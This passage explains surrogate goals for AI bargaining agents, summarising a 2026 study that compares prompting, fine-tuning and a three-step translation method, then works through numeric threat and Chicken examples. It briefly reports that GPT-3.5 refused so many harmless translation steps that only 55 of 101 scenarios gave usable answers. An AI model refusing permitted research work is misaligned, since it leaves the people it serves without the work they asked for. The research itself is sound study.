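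The agent's concern about burned money is a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, he acknowledges that surrogate goals do not stop extortion, because the agent may still hand over whatever the threatener demands.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. The main measure was whether a model gave in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, over 20 runs of each. For example, a model that had originally given in to the ordinary threat in 8 runs should give in to the burning threat in about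 8.

They compared four methods:

- a prompt explaining the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

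Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking changed when Oesterheld and colleagues looked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, fine-tuning by about 9, and the simple prompt by more than 5, or more than 10 without step-by-step reasoning. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on general ability tests, so the researchers favour it overall.

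The models were old by 2026, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this.

The study shows that a target can be made to treat two threats alike. Because it had no live threatener, it does not show that a threatener would believe this or switch to the harmless threat. If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) explains why this is difficult if Alice knows her costs and Bob does not.

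In an invented example, Alice can threaten Bob with advertising or with burning money. Bob's exit is worth $200 to her, his agent gives in to either threat 40 percent of the time, and she always carries out the threat if it refuses. If carrying out either threat would cost her $100, she expects to gain 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = $20 from making it. If Bob's agent then gives in to advertising threats only 35 percent of the time, her expected gain from them falls to $5, so she threatens to burn money instead, which is still worth $20 to her.

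But suppose she has spare advertising space, so an advertising threat costs her only $60. She still expects $31 from it after the cut, so she keeps using it. The agent now refuses more often, which hurts Bob. Cutting the response to 30 percent would make her switch, but her expected gain would then be $20 instead of the original $44. A threatener that loses this much has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal or look for another way to apply pressure.

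### What happens to strategic triggering

None of these methods removes the reasons for triggering a fallback, and most preserve those reasons by design. In the token version of Chicken, a player that gets its way by credibly threatening to dare still receives 5, and the loser receives 3 instead of 1.

A safe improvement cannot take away the reward for refusing from an agent that prefers the fallback. If firm 1 gets 7 from a closed slot, for example, the improvement has to leave it with at least 7.

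Rivalry can prevent an agreement. Suppose player 1 subtracts half of player 2's payoff from its own. Winning the original game of Chicken is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to it, but winning the token game is worth only 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, because the loser's payoff is higher. A player that expects to win would therefore refuse to sign. If each agent cares only about its lead over the other, no safe improvement exists.

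Rescaling can still make a penalty more effective. In the original game of Chicken, a player can gain at most 2 by daring instead of swerving, so a fee for daring has to exceed 2 to stop it altogether. In the token game, a player can gain at most 1, so a fee of just over 1 is enough. However, the players would have to know about the fee before signing, because it takes away the victory that a confident player was counting on.
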